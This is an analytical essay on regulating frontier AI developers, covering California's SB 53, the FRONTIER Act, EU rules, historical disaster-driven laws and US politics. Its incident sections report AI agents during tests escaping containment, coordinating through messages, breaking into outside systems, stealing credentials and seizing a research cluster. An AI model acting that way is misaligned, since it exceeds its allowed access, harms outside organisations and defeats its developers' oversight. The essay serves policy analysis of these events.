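# Regulating AGI developers: the likely forms, and whether penalties for safety failures can work

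## Who the rules are for, and why they are proposed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. AGI developers are companies that say they aim to build it, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For years, American developers managed safety on their own terms. Each wrote a safety framework describing the dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold, and could change the framework whenever it liked.

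California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. According to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, Illinois adds yearly audits from 2028, and several bills are before Congress. The European Union also has binding rules. Whether penalties for safety failures can make AI developers safer depends first on which companies the laws cover and what those companies would do voluntarily.

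### How a law picks out an AGI developer

The Californian, federal and European definitions are based on how many calculations it takes to train a model, a rough guide to how capable it will be, rather than on what a company hopes to build. Under SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. If a frontier developer and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. Companies that meet only the computation test must produce a short report on each model they release, as a California State Assembly analysis explains, and must also report serious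 incidents.

Computation is a crude but practical measure. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether a company can tell before training starts that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. An operation count does fairly well on both criteria, while a test of "general intelligence" would do badly.

The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds more financial tests. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) measures revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months and repeats the test on the first day of each month. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the bill, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending in a House committee. In a press release, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defends the tiers by arguing that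 not every AI developer needs the same regulation.

| Category | Training operations | Money | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: frontier developer | More than 10^26 | No test | Legislature, on the department's advice |
| California: large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Legislature, on the department's advice |
| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | More than 10^26 | No test | A Commerce Department under secretary, upwards only |
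| FRONTIER Act: large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over 36 months | The same official, upwards only |
| FRONTIER Act: very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, over 36 months | The same official, upwards only |
| EU: model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 (presumed), or a Commission decision | No test | European Commission |

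The spending test matters because a developer can spend heavily for years before it earns much. A laboratory that earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years would avoid the heavier duties in California but count as a large frontier developer under the federal bill. But a laboratory that spends $3 billion trying to build AGI directly and sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier under both, since each higher tier requires revenue. That looks like a gap in the definitions, and an odd one given what the laws are for.

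The under secretary also cannot lower the federal threshold, only raise it. If better methods make it possible to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, Congress would have to act to bring that model under the rules.

European law is more flexible because it doesn't rely on a compute threshold alone. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to belong to the systemic-risk category, but the Commission can also designate a model below that line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission says in its questions and answers that "a handful" of companies now develop such models. The law may be weaker on models that a company keeps to itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal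 model behind the best-known accident of 2026. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on training, so it applies before any release.

Both American texts mainly address catastrophic risk, and they define it almost identically. It is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

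### Rules before harm, penalties after it

The law can regulate a risky business through advance rules and after-the-fact penalties. Before a restaurant opens, for example, the owner needs a permit, and an inspector checks that the refrigerator is cold enough. These are advance rules because they apply whether or not anyone has fallen ill. If a diner gets food poisoning and the owner has to pay, the payment is an after-the-fact penalty. A fine for a warm refrigerator is also an after-the-fact penalty, even if nobody got sick, because it follows a breach.

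The fines in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act mostly punish a company for breaking a duty, such as failing to report an incident. A company can owe them without having hurt anybody, which is easy to miss when people talk about "penalties for accidents".

A rule that requires precautions in advance works only if someone already knows which precautions help. We know that refrigeration helps prevent food poisoning, so a rule can require restaurants to refrigerate food. We know less about which precautions work for frontier models, and much of that knowledge is held by the companies. Liability for harm lets a restaurant owner, who knows the kitchen best, choose the precautions. But it is effective only when victims can trace their illness to the restaurant and the owner has the money to pay, and it does not help a customer who has died.

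### The incentive gap

The standard economic argument against leaving precautions entirely to companies is that the developer pays the whole cost of a precaution but gets only part of the benefit. It has strong reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin it, but if its model breaks into a stranger's servers, much of the loss falls on the stranger, who may be neither a customer nor a shareholder. A precaution can therefore be well worth its cost to society but not to the company.

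Competition adds to this, because rivals keep training while a developer spends another month on checks. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed a serious breach in July, it announced stricter controls that would come "at the cost of research velocity". Even a developer that cares a good deal about strangers may hesitate to slow down if it expects a less careful rival to move ahead.

Anthropic's own policy is an example. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it had dropped the unconditional pledge and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. A competitor's position affects how much Anthropic would lose by pausing and whether a pause by one company would achieve much, but not how dangerous Anthropic's model is.

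California's legislature made a narrower complaint in the opening findings of SB 53. It said the major developers had already made it industry practice to publish safety frameworks, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

### The incidents of 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI models being tested at several companies broke into outsiders' computer systems. Regulators have had these events in mind since.

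In the largest case, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped the environment meant to contain them during internal tests of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents obtained limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging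 Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack first, on 16 July, and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, more or less by chance. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its own role the next day.

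Five days is not long, but the missed warnings are harder to excuse. The Next Web reports that a team inside OpenAI had seen agents gain forbidden internet access in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the testing. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, cannot settle why those warnings had no effect, because OpenAI's own investigation was outside the agreed scope. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. They admit that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. Their report is still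 the closest thing to an outside account of the attack.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found break-ins at three organisations, the earliest dating from April. In the worst, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a harmful software package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials stolen from a security company to get further in. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, told the victims on 27 July and published on 30 July. The disclosure was fast once the search began, but it came about three months after the first break-in. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed the break-ins.

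Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's overview of September, also lists Google among the companies that confirmed containment failures. The firm counts both escapes from a test environment and intrusions into live systems as containment failures, so Google's case may have been milder.

The slowest disclosure concerned Australia. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent with a research task about medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, but no individual patient data. Documents tabled in parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show that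 OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August. It did not tell the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Nine more days passed within government before the prime minister's office heard of it.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is better to inform "even with partial information". The company had waited because it wanted more facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports further admissions from the hearing that agents had got into data on at least five Australian government websites and that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. A victim that does not know it has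 been harmed cannot sue or complain, so its losses put no pressure on the company that caused them.

### How far the companies restrained themselves

According to Fladgate's summary, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that AI laboratories already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinated intervention. Some evidence supports him. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed training runs for its most advanced systems. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training. Both companies took these steps voluntarily, even though they disrupted their own work. OpenAI was also harmed by its own agents, which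 took administrator control of one of its research clusters, and it says it now spends more than $500,000 a day searching old records for similar behaviour.

The timing of these pauses weakens Zuckerberg's case, because they came after outsiders had been affected and mostly after the public knew. They are evidence that a visible failure can change what a developer does, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to penalize failures, but much weaker evidence that a developer will take enough care beforehand. Anthropic says that checking the internet connections before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped it find its problem sooner. Those are ordinary precautions, and the company went looking for the problem only after a rival's disclosure.

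OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September is better evidence for Zuckerberg's view, because the company acted on internal tests before any customer had the model. But its earlier breaches were in the news that month and governments were watching, so we cannot tell whether it would have done the same without that scrutiny.

The missed warnings of May and June may well have resulted from organisational confusion rather than a choice of speed over safety. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know what the other team had seen. But a company also decides how much to spend on getting bad news to the people in charge, and the same incentives affect that decision.

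Voluntary restraint is also easy to withdraw. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, after two years in which most leading developers had given such access. That same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down and laboratories to coordinate. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call. Established companies can have self-serving reasons to want coordination, but if each already had enough reason to slow down alone, it is hard to see why they would need an agreement.

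## Do accidents lead to regulation?

If companies can withdraw their promises so easily, only a law can bind them, and many people assume one is coming. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt the development of frontier models, said in an Associated Press story carried by WPXI that the "let it rip" position in Washington isn't tenable and will "break dramatically". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also assumes rules are coming when he asks the industry whether it would rather have them from the federal government or from fifty states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

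### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call regulation inevitable may only mean that some binding rule will apply to AGI developers, which has already happened in California and the European Union.

In some places, a regulator can stop a dangerous model by blocking its release or ordering the company to shut it down. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine it for refusing. SB 53 gives Californian officials no such power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in early December that three bills in Congress would create it, but none has passed.

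Or they may mean that regulators will have this power, and be able to use it, before a catastrophe. This version matters most for safety and is the hardest to support from history, because the usual historical argument is that laws come after disasters.

### The argument from past disasters

The argument that accidents lead to regulation starts with a new industry growing quickly under light rules. Its product is dangerous, but the harm is rare or scattered, so few voters think about it, while the companies that would pay for stricter rules follow the issue closely. The political scientist James Q. Wilson described this imbalance in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). Then a disaster makes the danger front-page news, opposing stricter rules becomes politically risky, and a law passes. By this argument, the same thing will happen to AI sooner or later, because it is also a fast-growing, dangerous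 industry.

American drug law is the most often cited example. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting but poisonous industrial solvent. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell but not the toxicity, which no law required it to test. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people that autumn, many of them children.

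Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tracked down most of the remaining bottles. They could legally seize them only because the drug was sold as an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no case.

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. The act required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could go ahead.

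The next big change followed thalidomide, a sedative sold in West Germany from 1957 that many women took for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations in roughly 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died in infancy. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the American manufacturer for better safety data and never approved the drug. But the company had given samples to doctors, and officials counted 17 American cases.

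Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and his bill was in trouble. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story. By October Congress had passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market by stubbornly applying the 1938 safety rule. The new requirement to prove effectiveness would not have kept it off, because thalidomide worked as a sedative.

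Regulation took longer in aviation. On 30 June 1956 two airliners that had left Los Angeles a few minutes apart collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Controllers did not keep aircraft apart in that airspace, and pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. Congress first funded radar and a temporary body to plan a better system. It passed the Federal Aviation Act only in August 1958, after two collisions that spring between airliners and military jets had killed another 61 people. The act gave a single agency authority over the airspace that civil and military aircraft shared.

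| Disaster | Toll | Time until the law | What was already under way | What the law added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | More than 100 deaths | About 8 months | A drug bill, in Congress since 1933 | Evidence of safety before sale |
| Thalidomide, withdrawn in West Germany in November 1961 | About 10,000 children harmed worldwide; 17 American cases counted | Under 11 months; under 3 from the *Post* story | Kefauver's hearings and bill | Proof of effectiveness; positive approval before sale |
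| Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | 128 deaths | Nearly 26 months | Plans to modernise air traffic control | One agency for civil and military airspace |

In all three cases, someone was already working on reform before the disaster, and the deaths persuaded enough legislators to vote for it. This partly supports the idea that accidents lead to stronger powers for regulators. But the FDA got the power to keep unsafe drugs off the market only after one had killed more than 100 people. The outcome was better with thalidomide because the FDA already had that power.

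### When a disaster changes policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied this question more systematically in *After Disaster* (1997). He examined "focusing events", a term from John Kingdon's earlier work on how problems reach a government's agenda. Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals that worse harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group of people, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time.

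The last condition affects who shapes the public account of a failure. Officials who know about a failure weeks before anyone else can prepare an explanation and perhaps a narrow fix, but if everyone learns of it at the same time, critics can use it before officials have agreed on an explanation.

Birkland used news coverage and testimony to Congress to compare what people discussed after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes led to much discussion about preventing damage, because an organised community of scientists and engineers was ready to explain what to do. Hurricanes had a much weaker comparable community, and the discussion tended to be about relief money. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a deadlock of more than a decade over oil pollution law. Opponents and defenders of nuclear power drew opposite conclusions from the Three Mile Island accident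 of 1979.

A disaster draws attention to a problem, and what happens next depends on whether an organised group has a solution to offer and how strong its opponents are. In a later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland added that attention doesn't guarantee learning. A legislature can rush through a law that has little to do with what went wrong.

### Disasters that changed little

In some industries, such as American social media, repeated scandals have led to little national law. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. In its first 25 years, Congress narrowed it in only one major way, with a 2018 exception for sex trafficking. In 2021 a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Congress held hearings, and in July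 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the bill died when that Congress ended without a House vote.

Privacy has a similar history. In 2017 hackers took personal data on about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Five years later a House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the floor. California and other states have passed their own privacy laws, but there is still no general federal law.

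Gun makers avoided new rules and also gained protection from lawsuits. In October 2002 two snipers killed ten people around Washington. Victims and their families sued the maker of the rifle and the shop it came from, and won a $2.5 million settlement in 2004. More than thirty cities and counties had also sued the industry. In 2005 Congress passed a law that blocked most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes committed with their products. In 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School, and about four months later the Senate rejected wider background checks.

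Birkland's conditions partly explain the missing laws on social media and data breaches. The harms of social media are gradual and people dispute their causes, and victims of a data breach can rarely trace a later fraud to it. The conditions explain the gun cases less well if we look only at the event. Sandy Hook was sudden, horrifying and known to everyone at once, and reformers had a bill, but they faced stronger opposition.

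Lists of disasters that produced laws give a biased picture of how often accidents lead to regulation, because they leave out the disasters that produced none. Suppose a century had forty industrial disasters, and eight of them led to a major law. A historian who starts from the eight laws will find a disaster behind every one and may well conclude that disasters cause laws, even though only one disaster in five was followed by a law. The lists also omit laws that needed no disaster, such as SB 53, which California passed in 2025, before any of the break-ins of 2026.

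Birkland's comparison is better evidence than such a list because he included events that changed little. But he studied only a few kinds of hazard in one country, so nobody can use his results to calculate the probability that an AI accident will lead to a law.

### Australia and the United States after the same accidents

Australia looks like a clear case of an accident followed by regulation. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes the plan as a response to the break-in at the Medicare statistics portal. The regulator would enforce standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Companies would have to control serious risks throughout a model's development and use, and tell the government quickly when a model acts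 against its developer's intentions.

But the government had already decided to regulate. In a speech on 15 July, Albanese promised national AI standards that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory", according to the law firm Gadens' summary, *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation* (2026). OpenAI's agent had broken into the portal by then, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian authorities for another eight weeks. Hugging Face had not yet disclosed its own attack. On 20 July the government published a list of consumer safety priorities that pointed to further reforms, and on 20 August parliament set up a joint committee to examine whether existing law was adequate, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

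The Medicare breach became public in late September. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C said in its *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, that the review would inform "the development of Australia's AI Standards", which was clearly in progress. The department also asked whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were enough to deter such incidents.

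Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister responsible for technology, said the breach had confirmed the government's priorities were right. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian-language report based on Australian coverage, adds that ministers then planned to introduce a bill by the end of the year and pass it early in 2027. Charlton had an interest in defending the government's priorities, but the dates support his claim.

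The breach probably affected the plan's content and urgency more than its existence. Rapid notification is a direct response to OpenAI's 83-day silence. Albanese also promised "significant penalties" and independent evaluation of models (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*).

In November, though, these were still promises. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but officials were asked only to consider deadlines for incident reporting, and no rule or start date was set (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). On 1 December, Information Age still expected the legislation in 2027.

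The United States seemed to have more reason to react, because OpenAI is American and the Hugging Face attack was much larger than the Medicare breach. Lieu and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident. But according to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a structured test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill as written would probably not have applied to it. Birkland warned about this kind of mismatch.

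Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. By early December Congress had still passed no law on frontier safety. The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, but the White House remains Republican. The law firm Crowell & Moring forecasts in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that bipartisan interest may create openings, while divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster than Congress, as they did on privacy.

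It's too early to count Congress as a counterexample. Less than five months passed between OpenAI's admission and early December, while the drug law of 1938 took about eight months and the aviation act more than two years. Congress also now has a community of specialists with detailed bills ready, which is what Birkland would look for.

The accidents fit his definition only in part. They were sudden and new, and they showed that worse was possible. But the victims were a technology company, a few other organisations and a statistics website, so the public had little reason to grieve. In the Medicare case, officials also knew before the public did. Information Age reports that documents tabled in parliament show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. They had several days to prepare, and ministers presented a taskforce and a reassuring message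 to the press.

### Whether harm without deaths is enough

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as saying the impact was "relatively minor". He was right about the immediate damage. Can accidents of this size lead to a regulator having the power to stop a model?

The years before 1938 suggest that smaller harms often can't bring about regulation by themselves. While the drug bill sat in Congress, FDA officials toured the country with an exhibition of products that had hurt or killed people, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. These harms helped build a case for reform, but for more than four years they weren't enough to get the bill passed.

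Three Mile Island is the best precedent for an accident leading to stricter regulation without clear harm to the public. A reactor there partly melted down, and researchers found no clear health effects among people living nearby. Regulators still tightened requirements for operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had authority over the country's reactors, so it could act quickly without waiting for Congress to create a regulator.

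Australia is an intermediate case. It had no AI regulator, but its government already wanted mandatory standards, and a breach that did little direct damage led it to strengthen them. Small accidents seem to matter most where someone has, or will soon have, the power to act on them. In a divided legislature, they are more likely to produce hearings and draft bills than laws.

Accidents abroad can also lead to regulation in the United States. Congress tightened drug regulation in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster, which had happened mostly in other countries. An AI accident that killed people in Europe or Asia might likewise lead Congress to regulate AI, particularly if an American model caused it.

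### An accident too large to learn from

The argument from disasters holds only if society can still respond after the first big one. This was true of Elixir Sulfanilamide. Massengill had made 240 gallons, and inspectors recovered nearly all of it before anyone else could drink it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error doesn't work for dangers that could end humanity or permanently cripple it, because there would be no chance to try again. If a future AI system permanently escaped human control, a law passed afterwards would not help.

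An optimist might reply that small accidents usually come before large ones. The break-ins of 2026 were warnings of this kind, and several companies changed their practices because of them. I give this argument some weight, but it is incomplete.

We hear only about accidents that somebody noticed, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching old records. As models become more capable, the most damaging failures may also be the hardest to notice, so a run of small, visible accidents doesn't guarantee that we will have any warning of the next serious one.

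A catastrophe far smaller than human extinction could also happen before the law takes effect. Suppose Congress waited for a deadly accident and then took 8 to 26 months to pass a bill, as in the three historical cases. Hashim and colleagues report that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, which they consider the strongest of the current federal bills, would take effect 18 months after passage. Those measures would then apply between two and nearly four years after the accident. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately after the bill passed.

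## The political forces for and against binding rules

Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, and many of them campaigned on AI. Their majority could affect whether Congress gives anyone the power to stop a dangerous model before a deadly accident. But President Donald Trump can veto their bills, and members who agree that AI needs rules still disagree about whether a federal law should override state AI laws.

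### Voters and the new Congress

In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey earlier in the year found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans (cited in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

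People can hold such an opinion without voting on it, so the exit polls are more useful. In one that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But because the question combined the two subjects, someone angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills would have given the same answer as someone afraid of a rogue model. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. Prices mattered too. Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?* reports that about six in ten voters in another poll were very concerned about the cost of groceries. The election probably gave Congress a mandate to do something about AI, but these results are weak evidence of a mandate for safety audits.

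Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats by 25 November, with three races undecided, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Some counts are a seat lower because trackers update at different times. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues still put the House at 259 to 173 and the Senate at 56 to 44. A recount in Minnesota and two runoffs in Louisiana can't change who controls the House.

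These majorities are large, but not large enough for Democrats to pass most laws alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Before the election, Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress (The Rio Times, *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*, 2026), although he has since said he might work with Democrats on healthcare. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a federal AI law will need either his acceptance or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

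The way Congress divides work among committees also makes AI bills harder to pass. Saxena reports that the bipartisan AI package of June 2026 would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its sponsors split it into eleven. A select committee on AI might help, but according to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which can help write bills and explain incidents to colleagues but has no formal power to move a bill forward.

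### From California's veto to the White House Accord

California nearly had a much stricter law in 2024. SB 1047, which the legislature passed that August, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

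Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost rather than use, so it would cover large models doing harmless work but miss small ones in dangerous settings. He asked a group of experts for advice, and on 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. The new law relied mainly on disclosure and incident reporting and dropped the shutdown and audit requirements. The veto therefore delayed regulation by a year and weakened it. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November, and according to Crowell & Moring, his plans include independently verified safety standards, with fines for violating them.

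Opponents of state laws then turned to Congress. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Republicans put it in a budget bill. States that kept enforcing such laws would have lost federal funding, as Butler (2025) explains in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

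That margin overstates senators' attachment to state laws. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican whose amendment removed the moratorium, had objected to blocking state laws before Congress passed its own protections for children and artists. By March 2026 she was sponsoring a bill that combined such protections with preemption, under which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. The Senate had rejected preemption that offered nothing in exchange, so a bargain remains possible.

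An attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states", as quoted in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Congress can override a state law, but a president can't do so by instructing federal agencies. By May the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws had stalled, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

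Pressure on individual states worked better. In February the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier safety bill by Republican Doug Fiefia. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In May, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. An administration can evidently change state laws with a legal theory that no judge has accepted. The effect may not last, though, since Fiefia has unseated a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote and plans to bring his bill back.

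In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift afterward in the administration as well, among officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. By early May they were considering requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing certain models, and Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, compared the idea to the FDA's review of drugs. The order Trump eventually signed set up voluntary reviews, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

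Trump again chose a voluntary approach after the summer's break-ins. On 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

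The accord could help or hurt the case for a law. Companies that have promised to accept outside auditors will find it harder to tell Congress that outside audits are unworkable. But Trump can point to the accord as a reason not to sign anything stronger. President Joe Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, and Congress didn't turn them into law.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state laws

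Congress can preempt state law in two main ways. It can set a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more.

Under Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, no state could "adopt or enforce" a rule that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: what they disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they manage those risks, and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), also from Trahan's office, names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

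States would keep many powers. They could apply general laws that don't single out AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children, and set conditions for AI that state agencies buy. California could still prosecute OpenAI for fraud, for example, but could no longer require it to publish a safety framework. SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers would probably survive because they fall outside the three subjects. State attorneys general could also request the federal reports and sue to enforce many of the federal duties.

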